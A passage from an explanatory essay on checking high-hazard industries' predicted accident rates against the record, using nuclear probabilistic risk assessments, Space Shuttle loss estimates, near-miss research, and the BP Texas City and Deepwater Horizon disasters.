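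Even a design that rules out all of these explanations does not show which group is right. Agreement with "safety comes first" is too vague to check against later events. Researchers can learn more by also asking each person to predict a number, such as how many leaks above a certain size the plant will have in the next 12 months. A year later, they can count the leaks and see whether managers, frontline staff or both expected too few.

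## Comparing predicted accident rates with what happened

Firms in several high-hazard industries already predict how often a particular accident will happen, usually because a regulator or customer wants a figure. Anyone who later knows the number of accidents and the exposure can check whether the firm predicted too few, and by how much.

### How a risk assessment produces a rate

Most of these figures come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, describes how analysts build one.

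Analysts start with an initiating event that disturbs normal operation, such as a pipe break, a fire or an earthquake. They list the safety systems that should respond and follow each combination of success and failure to its outcome, which produces an event tree. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. Operating records supply many of the component failure rates. The overall accident rate is then

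r = Σ f_i × p_i

where f_i is how often initiating event i happens per year and p_i is the probability that the safeguards then fail.

Suppose a hypothetical nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Its backup generators all fail on one such occasion in 500, and the crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in five. The expected frequency of this sequence is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of sequences. For nuclear plants, the total is usually the core damage frequency, which is how often per reactor-year the fuel is damaged badly enough to endanger the public if the radioactive material escaped.

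Multiplying the probabilities of several failures quickly gives a very small number, but the result is valid only if each probability accounts for the failures before it. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. Raju's counterexample is the Fukushima complex in Japan, where a single tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

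Modern PRAs avoid the simplest form of this mistake. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, drew attention to how one cause can make several components fail. But analysts can include only the shared causes they think of, and they have to estimate how often each will occur.

### The Poisson test

Suppose a firm predicts a rate r, and observers then record k accidents over an exposure T. If the prediction is right, the expected number of accidents is rT. If accidents also happen independently and at a constant rate, their number N follows a Poisson distribution:

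P(N = n) = e^(−rT) × (rT)^n / n!

The probability of seeing k or more accidents is 1 minus the sum of these terms from n = 0 to n = k − 1. A very small probability means the firm was either extremely unlucky or wrong about the rate.

The size of the error is the ratio of the realized rate to the predicted rate:

K = (k / T) / r = k / (rT)

A K of 1 means the prediction matched the record. A K above 1 points to overconfidence, and a K below 1 to excessive caution. K should be read alongside the probability, because a single accident can produce a large K by chance.

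Boeing's estimate for the batteries of its 787 airliner is an unusually simple case because the prediction and the record concern the same component on the same aircraft. According to Raju, Boeing told regulators during certification that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in every 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in 52,000 flight hours, and the whole fleet was grounded for inspection. Boeing's rate implied 0.0052 events in that time, so K is about 385, and the probability of two or more events was about 1 in 74,000. People remember this prediction because it failed, and a manufacturer makes many others, but even if 1,000 such estimates were all correct, a discrepancy this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in any of them.

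When a PRA gives a range, the test should use the mean. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analysts are 90% sure that the rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times higher because the high values pull it up. Testing the median would overstate the firm's overconfidence by that factor.

### Three, six or eight nuclear accidents

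By the end of 2012, the world's nuclear power reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. The US regulator's goal is for PRA estimates of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If that had been the true rate worldwide, the expected number of core-damage accidents by then would have been about 1.5.

Raju counts eight accidents. Two occurred at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one each occurred at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). The other three were at separate reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Other analysts count Fukushima as one accident, and some leave out the less severe accidents at Saint-Laurent and Greifswald.

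| Counting rule | Accidents | K | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 5.2 | 0.0002 |
| The same list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3.9 | 0.005 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only, one each | 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Whether the record is consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore depends on the counting rule. Six or eight accidents are very hard to reconcile with that rate, but three are unremarkable. Published estimates of the worldwide rate vary for the same reason. Those that Siu and colleagues list range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, depending on which accidents and reactors they include.

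Raju argues for counting the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed its own years to the exposure. That is right for K, which compares rates per reactor. But the Poisson formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so counting them separately there exaggerates the evidence. The fairest summary of Raju's list pairs the K of 5.2 from eight accidents with the Poisson probability of 0.005 from six.

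At Saint-Laurent in 1969, about 50 kg of fuel melted. Whether smaller accidents like this one belong on the list depends on what the PRA predicted. Siu and colleagues show that past PRAs have used different endpoints, from a drop in the water level around the fuel to large-scale melting. An analyst should take the endpoint from the prediction and commit to it before counting, because anyone who chooses it afterward can pick the one that gives the result they want.

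### Vendors' figures for new reactors

Raju mainly challenges a set of much lower estimates. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at about 1 in 1.4 million, and Westinghouse put that of its AP1000 at about 1 in 2 million. Officials of India's state nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju tests these figures with Bayes' theorem, first treating all accident rates as equally likely and then updating on the number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. The result is the probability that the true rate is no higher than the vendor's figure. With Fukushima counted once, that probability is about 4 in 10²⁴ for Kudankulam and 3 in 10¹⁸ for the EPR. The counting rule hardly matters here, because at a rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, even three accidents would have had a probability of less than one in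 a billion.

The calculation shows that the world's reactors have had accidents more often than once in 10 million reactor-years. But the vendors' estimates were for new designs, and the record comes from older ones, since no EPR or AP1000 had yet operated.

Raju tries to answer this objection by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability for the EPR rises to about 1 in 10¹¹, which is still negligible. But this model assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the early reactors. On Raju's count of eight accidents, the historical rate is about 1 in 1,900. To match their predicted rates, the EPR would have to be about 740 times safer than the average reactor in the record, and the Kudankulam reactors more than 5,000 times safer. The 50-fold limit nearly rules out such improvements before the model uses any data. Raju acknowledges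 that the limit affects the numbers and that readers may choose another.

An improvement of several hundredfold would be extraordinary, so a vendor who claims one should have to provide strong evidence. The older record is a good reason to doubt the vendors' figures, but it cannot justify odds of a trillion to one against them.

The vendors also may not have fully believed their own numbers. Raju notes that suppliers refused to accept even limited liability for accidents in India. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, insuring a reactor against the full legal cap of about 25 billion rupees should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year. Raju concludes that the industry does not trust its PRAs when its own money is at stake. The suppliers may also have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, a possibility Raju raises, or they may have wanted to avoid lawsuits. Even so, their refusal fits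 poorly with confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million.

### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues wrote their guide partly in response to calculations of this kind, which became common after Fukushima. They object that a worldwide accident rate treats all plants as interchangeable. Recent PRA estimates for US boiling water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20, because the plants have different cooling systems, numbers of generators and local hazards. Plants have also changed over time, often because of an accident or a PRA. A rate that includes Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence about the current risk at a particular plant in Ohio.

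Independent data partly support the claim that safety has improved. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946. The yearly rate per operating reactor of events costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly after Chernobyl, but has not declined significantly since. The typical event became cheaper after 1980, but the most expensive ones became more extreme, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. A fall in the rate of costly events is therefore weak evidence that catastrophes have become rarer.

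Wheatley and colleagues write that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that PRAs understate the risk. They also report that PRA specialists defend the assessments by saying most are limited in scope, often covering only normal operation or only faults that begin inside the plant. Fukushima does not refute a PRA that leaves out tsunamis, but a manager who quotes that PRA's result as the plant's total risk is still overconfident.

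The accident record for US plants does not clearly conflict with their PRAs. Recent PRA estimates of core-damage frequency at operating plants average about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. US reactors of the current type had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The expected number at the average PRA rate is 0.19, so K is about 5. However, the chance of at least one accident was still 17%, so a single accident is weak evidence about whether the estimates are accurate. The comparison is also not a fair test of foresight, because the estimates were made decades after Three Mile Island and describe plants that had since been improved.

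The differences between plants prevent anyone from reading one plant's risk off a worldwide average, but they do not prevent a test of many predictions together. If plant i has its own predicted rate r_i and exposure T_i, the expected number of accidents across all plants is

Σ r_i × T_i

and under the same assumption of independence the total still follows a Poisson distribution. The plants need not be alike, and each rate can change whenever an operator improves a plant. The test needs only a dated PRA for each plant and year, with a common definition of the accident. Raju's calculation lacks this, because it applies a single rate to every reactor in the world.

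Siu and colleagues make the more basic objection that "PRAs do not make predictions." They compare a PRA to a model of two fair dice, which gives 7 as the most likely total, with a probability of 1 in 6, but does not predict that the next roll will be a 7. Similarly, an accident that follows an unlikely sequence does not prove a PRA wrong.

A gambler can't tell from a single roll whether a model of the dice is any good, but can find out by recording 1,000 rolls. The guide puts the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year. This is a forecast whose calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and what happens) can be checked, and a long enough record could show that it is too low.

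Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that reactor accidents are too rare to validate PRAs against accident statistics. They base their confidence in PRAs on peer review, inspections, studies of near-accidents and data on the parts. The data on parts are encouraging, because failure rates from operating experience were reasonably consistent with the PRAs for four of five types of safety system. A lack of data hindered the comparison for the fifth. Early PRAs that relied on expert judgment overestimated how often initiating events would occur.

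A firm can therefore show that its predictions about pumps and power cuts are calibrated. But accurate figures for the parts do not guarantee an accurate total, because a PRA may omit an accident sequence or misjudge how failures combine. If, as the regulator's reply implies, no record could count against the total, then a firm cannot use any record to show that the total is calibrated. A PRA may still be the best guide to which pump to replace first, but its total deserves less trust than its rankings. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between PRAs and worldwide statistics should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

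### The Space Shuttle

Two of the Space Shuttle program's 135 flights ended in the loss of the orbiter and its crew: Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. People inside and outside NASA had estimated the probability of such a loss beforehand.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

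The same disagreement appeared over the main engines alone. NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and the engines' manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. For solid-fuel rockets, a range safety officer counted past failures and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

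*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects other estimates from the life of the program. The table combines them with Feynman's.

| Date | Origin of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
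| 1986 | NASA managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA's full-scope PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | NASA, looking back at the first flight | about 1 in 12 |

At the managers' rate, NASA should have expected 0.00135 losses in 135 flights. It had two, so K, the ratio of actual to expected losses, is about 1,500. The probability of two or more losses at that rate was about one in a million. At the engineers' rate, the expected number of losses was 1.35, K is 1.5, and the probability of two or more was 39%.

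Feynman gathered these estimates after Challenger, so hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Counting only the 110 later flights, which included one loss, avoids this problem. The probability of at least one loss in those flights was about 1 in 900 at the managers' rate and 67% at the engineers', so the managers' figure fails this test too, even though NASA had redesigned the vehicle by then.

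This is among the strongest evidence of a wrong safety estimate in any high-hazard industry, but it does not prove that the managers believed their number. Feynman left open whether they exaggerated "for internal or external consumption". If they privately agreed with the engineers, they were being dishonest rather than overconfident.

NASA's later PRAs came much closer to the actual loss rate. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. It compared this with two losses in the first 129 missions, or 1 in 65, and concluded that the figures agreed closely. But the analysts already knew about both accidents and had included their causes in the model, so the agreement does not show that a PRA could have predicted them. The 1 in 85 also describes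 the Shuttle after many safety improvements, while the 1 in 65 is an average over all 129 missions.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the late PRA to estimate the risk at earlier milestones, given the design at the time. This produced the 1 in 12 figure for the first flight. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, by almost a factor of ten overall. In the late 1990s, however, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. According to Benjamin and colleagues, more debris then struck the Shuttle, and the risk of losing it rose by about 80%.

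The retrospective figure may be somewhat too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every early flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss would have been only about 12%. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 79%. The clean record before Challenger is therefore about six times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the retrospective one, but a 12% chance is too high to rule out the retrospective figure.

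### Correcting for underappreciated risk

Benjamin and colleagues asked how much risk a careful PRA would have missed before the accidents. They call this "unknown or underappreciated" risk. They think the missed Shuttle risk was mainly underappreciated, because NASA already knew that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter, but underestimated both dangers.

Their method starts from Hamlin's retrospective estimate of the total risk before each flight. They then imagine a PRA team that had never seen the two accidents. In the list of accident scenarios, they replace the high early probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with the much lower values from the late PRA. The new sum represents the risk that the team would have known about, and the factor they want is

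K = total risk / known risk

This ratio is calculated as before, but with a retrospective model's estimate instead of the realized rate and a reconstructed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead of the prediction. The ratio was about 5 just before the 25th flight and about 3 before the 87th.

A planner can use such a factor to correct a new PRA. If the PRA for a new spacecraft gives a risk of 1 in 500 and the factor is 5, the planner should assume a total risk of 1 in 100. In a longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues recommend a factor of about 2 for a new system that uses familiar technology and faces little time pressure. They recommend about 5, and up to 10 in the most extreme cases, for new technology built under significant time pressure by a hierarchical organization that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety. They recommend no correction for a system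 with at least 125 flights and a stable failure rate. They also quote NASA's safety advisory panel, which warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of the agency's new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially in early operations.

For nuclear power, Benjamin and colleagues compare the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years with the actual record. Three accidents happened in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the estimate. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk at the time of the study was 4 to 10 times what it predicted.

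The upper figure is less secure than the lower, because ending a period soon after an accident always makes the rate look high. Also, the Reactor Safety Study assessed American reactors, while the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design. On the other hand, Benjamin and colleagues use the most lenient counting rule. With the eight accidents Raju counts, the factor for the whole period would be about 10.

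The reconstructed PRA is a weak point in the Shuttle factors. Nobody knows what probability a careful team would have assigned to booster failure in 1981, and the method assumes the team would have used the value that applied after NASA had fixed the problem. A good team might have chosen a higher one, as Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 suggests. The factors also describe the error of a hypothetical PRA rather than the managers' error. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of more than 8,000 compared with the retrospective 1 in 12.

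Some of the supporting evidence does not involve predictions. Across 19 families of launch vehicles, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues treat this fourfold difference as a sign of risks that engineers had not yet discovered. But most of these rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment to compare with the failure rate, and an engineer who expected a quarter of the first five launches to fail would not have been overconfident.

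A more serious weakness is that the factor comes from programs that had accidents. Suppose 100 space programs each correctly predict a loss rate of 1 in 100 flights, and each flies 50 times. About 40 of them will lose at least one vehicle. Those 40 will average 1.27 losses each, or about 1 in 40 flights, so a researcher who studied only them would find a K of about 2.5 even though none of the programs was overconfident. The opposite error is also possible, because a program with a serious hidden flaw may end before the flaw causes an accident, and its PRA will then look accurate.

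*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) avoids much of this selection by including vehicles that never failed. Cross and Vesely examined the first two flights of new or significantly modified launch vehicles from developers with at least five earlier successes. Of 151 such launches since 1980, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. They report that new vehicles have failed significantly more often in early flights than PRAs predicted, because a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already removed. The risk on a first flight can be ten times the risk for the mature vehicle. They do not give the original prediction for each vehicle, so their data do not yield a K, but the data support the view that a PRA's risk estimate for a new system should be raised substantially even when the system has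 had no accidents.

### How much a clean record can prove

Most high-hazard firms have never had the catastrophe they are trying to predict. With no accidents, the Poisson probability reduces to e^(−rT). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 5% level is the one for which this equals 0.05:

r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After T years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. By the same rule, the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight. The Reactor Safety Study called it significant that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a fuel-melting accident, but that record could support only an upper bound of about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, far above the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000.

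India's prime minister made a similar error in 2011, when he called the country's safety record over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". By the time of Raju's analysis, India had 394 reactor-years without a major accident, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 130 per reactor-year on the rate of major accidents.

To support a claimed accident rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, a firm would need about 300,000 years of operation without an accident, which a fleet of 100 reactors would take 3,000 years to accumulate. Pooling data from more plants shortens the wait, but the plants must either be similar or each have its own dated prediction. The same test can check far smaller rates where exposure builds up quickly, as with chatbot conversations.

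Detecting overconfidence takes less exposure than confirming safety, but it usually requires accidents. The table assumes a predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It gives the number of accidents needed to reject that prediction at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing that many if the true rate is 3 or 10 times higher.

| Reactor-years | Accidents needed | Chance if the true rate is 3 times higher | Chance if the true rate is 10 times higher |
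|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 12% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 19% | 88% |
| 15,000 | 5 | 47% | over 99% |

A single operator with 500 reactor-years of experience would probably fail to notice even a tenfold error in its predicted accident rate. Worldwide experience up to 2012 had slightly less than an even chance of revealing a threefold error. A nonsignificant result from a small fleet is therefore no evidence that the operator's predictions are calibrated.

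Feynman accepted that no practical number of test flights could confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000, because they would yield only a string of perfect flights. But he argued that if the true risk was much higher, a reasonable number of flights would produce malfunctions and near failures, as NASA's earlier flights had.

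## Near misses and injury rates as evidence

Major accidents are too rare to test a firm's beliefs about its safety, but Feynman's argument about malfunctions suggests counting smaller failures instead. A nuclear plant that has never had a meltdown has still had pump failures, power cuts and operator mistakes, and its owner can count many of these. Researchers and companies mostly count worker injuries and near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did not.

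The reasoning depends on a simple product:

accident rate = rate of the frequent event × probability that it escalates

A count of frequent events helps estimate the risk of a major accident only if the events and the accident share causes. A corroded pipe can cause both gas leaks that explode and gas leaks that never ignite, so fewer leaks should mean fewer explosions. Falls on a staircase have nothing to do with the pipe, so new handrails will reduce falls without changing the chance of an explosion.

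The probability that an incident escalates also has to stay about the same. A refinery that halves its leaks while its gas detectors deteriorate may be no safer than before.

### From near misses to an accident rate

Nuclear engineers call an event that could have led to core damage a precursor. In precursor analysis, they record each such event, estimate the probability that it would have ended in core damage, add up the probabilities and divide by the exposure:

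r ≈ (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / T

Here c_i is the probability of core damage given event i, and T is the number of reactor-years. The analyst then compares r with the core damage frequency in the plants' own PRAs. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains that precursor analysis adds up only the accident sequences that began, so experience replaces a PRA's estimates of how often each sequence begins.

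*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) shows how to calculate c_i for a single event. Suppose a reactor loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out of action. The analyst takes a PRA model of the plant, sets the probability of losing outside power to one and that of every other initiating event to zero, marks the generator as failed, and runs the model. For a typical boiling water reactor, c_i is 0.0013, or about 1 in 770.

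If equipment was unavailable but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates the extra risk during the outage. In another example, the loss of one backup feedwater pump raised a reactor's core damage frequency from 0.000039 to 0.000074 a year. Over one month, that increase adds 0.0000029 to the probability of core damage.

The table applies these two values to an invented fleet with 500 reactor-years of operation, and adds a flood that nearly caused an accident.

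| Event | Number | Core damage probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump unavailable for a month | 30 | 0.0000029 | 0.0001 |
| Outside power lost with one generator out | 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0052 |
| Flood that leaves a single power line working | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |

The total is 0.0253, which gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If the plants' PRAs average 1 in 100,000, they understate the risk about fivefold. The Poisson test could not have detected this understatement, because the fleet has had no accidents.

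But the flood contributes 79% of the total. If it had struck a year after the study ended, the estimate would have been about 1 in 95,000, almost the same as the plants' own figure. Although precursor analysis uses many more events than accident statistics do, a few severe ones still account for most of the estimate.

### What nuclear precursors show

Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to four groups of countries. They used published precursor probabilities for the United States, and for other countries they converted scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale (0 to 7) into rough probabilities. The major accidents in the last column are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the events that the 2011 tsunami caused at two Fukushima sites.

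| Region | Reactor-years | Events at levels 0–1 | Events at level 3 or above | Core damage frequency | Without major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 245 | 15 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 245 | 7 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| North and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 86 | 7 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 57 | 12 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 7,100 |
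| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 12 | 15 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2,100 |

The estimate for American plants since 1980 has an 80% range of about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 12,500. Recent PRAs for US plants average about 1 in 20,000, which is within that range, so the precursor data provide no evidence that American operators are overconfident today.

The 1970s look very different. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, whereas the US regulator's precursor analysis put the rate for 1969 to 1979 at about one per 430. Three Mile Island accounts for roughly half of that rate. Without it, the figures in the table imply about one accident per 1,000 reactor-years before 1980, some 20 times the study's estimate. Most of these precursors happened before the accident, so an analyst could in principle have detected the underestimate beforehand. Wheatley and colleagues find that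 the American rate then fell about a hundredfold, and credit the improvements that followed Three Mile Island.

The agreement since 1980 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probability assigned to each event comes from a PRA model. If the model omits a way the accident could progress, both figures will be too low. The regulator's models failed to capture 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Precursors are therefore better evidence of how often potential accidents start than of how they would progress.

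In Japan, the frequent events and the disaster had different causes. Years of minor faults had revealed little about the danger from tsunamis, which seldom cause such faults. Including the events of March 2011 makes the estimate for Japan's group nearly ten times higher. A company whose greatest danger is a rare outside shock can therefore have a reassuring precursor record until an accident happens.

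### When a near miss raises confidence

People inside an organization may take a precursor as good news because nothing terrible happened, while an analyst who adds up precursors counts it as bad news.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. In their first experiment, participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. Because only luck separated the near miss from the failure, participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

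A second set of studies tested how near misses affect decisions. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures, but only one group read an additional paragraph about near misses. That group more often chose the riskier option. Its members felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking managers for a probability in a questionnaire could therefore miss the effect, and an observer would have to look at their decisions.

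A calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a manager thinks a plant is equally likely to be sound or fragile. A sound plant has a 1% chance of a leak in any week, and one leak in 1,000 ignites. A fragile plant has a 5% chance of a leak, and one in 100 ignites. The plant then has a leak that does not ignite. The probability that it is fragile should rise from 50% to

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 83%

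A manager who considers only that the leak did not ignite, and not that it occurred, would arrive at 49.8% and feel very slightly safer.

Some near misses are a good reason for reassurance. If a relief valve opens as designed, the event is evidence that the valve works as well as evidence that the pressure got too high. It is a mistake, though, to credit the safeguards when the wind or the absence of a spark prevented the accident.

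Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water drilling. The study tested individuals' hypothetical choices, so it shows how a near miss can produce overconfidence, but not how often this happens in companies.

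Official records can make near misses look more reassuring than they should. The nuclear event scale rates a near miss no higher than level 3, however close it came to an accident. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) calculate that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident would be rated 6 if the score reflected expected harm. The tsunami that led to the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns also flooded four reactors at Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, where operators kept control partly because one outside power line survived. The database lists all four at level 3.

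### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, had a very low personal injury rate before March 23, 2005. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reconstructed what happened that day in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

Workers were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline when they overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower stood 158 feet high, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An explosion at 1:20 p.m. killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the vent system, and injured another 180. Authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors.

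At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to review its five US refineries. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, which is the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions. As those rates improved, the company gained a false sense of confidence. Through 2005, two injury rates were the only safety measures among the key indicators in each refinery's business plan.

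BP had better evidence in its own files. Texas City recorded 399 leaks and other losses of containment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. It had 1,788 overdue equipment inspections in 2004. In 2003 BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections across the company, but their next annual report to the committee contained neither figure. Managers also combined data from different refineries as they passed it upward, which hid trends at individual sites.

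After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP acknowledged to the British safety regulator that injury rates could "provide a false sense of security". Yet in June 2005, three months after the Texas City explosion, the company prepared a paper on its safety record that covered deaths and injuries but left out process safety measures.

Overconfidence was strongest among the executives who read the injury rates. People at the refinery were much less confident. A consultant's study in January 2005 reported concern about the condition of the equipment and found training inadequate. The site's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that Texas City "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

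BP may have knowingly accepted the risk rather than been overconfident, since many workers believed that it would not spend enough on maintenance. The Baker Panel could not determine whether the company ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The panel also conducted its interviews after the explosion, when hindsight may have made the warnings look clearer. But the leak counts and the Grangemouth exchange predate the accident, so evidence against relying on the injury rate was already available.

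In May 2006 the panel surveyed staff and contractors at all five refineries, and 7,451 of 10,298 people replied. These are the percentages at Texas City who agreed with four negative statements:

| Statement | Operators | Maintenance technicians | Contractors | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety is secondary to production in my work group | 33 | 37 | 46 | 7 |
| Workers don't bother to report minor process incidents | 47 | 56 | 61 | 29 |
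| Process equipment is not regularly maintained | 33 | 34 | 41 | 19 |
| My training did not make the process safety risks clear | 35 | 42 | 39 | 17 |

The gap index between operators and operations managers ranges from 14 to 26 points, several times the 5.2 points in the hospital survey. Some of this may come from the wording, because "my work group" means different things to operators and managers, so both could be answering accurately.

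The survey also came 14 months after the explosion. By then BP had shut the whole refinery for six months, inspected it and begun to restart it, and managers said the culture was changing. The answers therefore cannot show what either group believed before March 2005. The panel also had no results from other companies for comparison. Two years later, few organizations had used the panel's questionnaire, according to *The impact of the BP baker report*, which surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list.

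At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state, 95% of employees in jobs close to the hazards said the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, the best result of the five refineries. The panel still saw signs of overconfidence there because the site resisted outside programs meant to find and reduce its risks.

### Deepwater Horizon and the noise in injury rates

Five years after Texas City, injury rates again looked good just before a disaster. On the evening of April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. Executives from both companies had visited the rig that day, and it had gone seven years without an injury that caused a worker to miss work.

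The presidential commission on the spill found that the people in charge had misread a pressure test that showed the cement had not sealed the well. It also described a near miss four months earlier on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, where oil and gas entered a well while the crew was replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Seven years without a lost-time injury did not measure whether a crew could interpret the pressure test, whereas the North Sea near miss happened during almost the same operation.

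Injury rates are also a noisy measure of everyday injuries. US companies usually report the total recordable incident rate:

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

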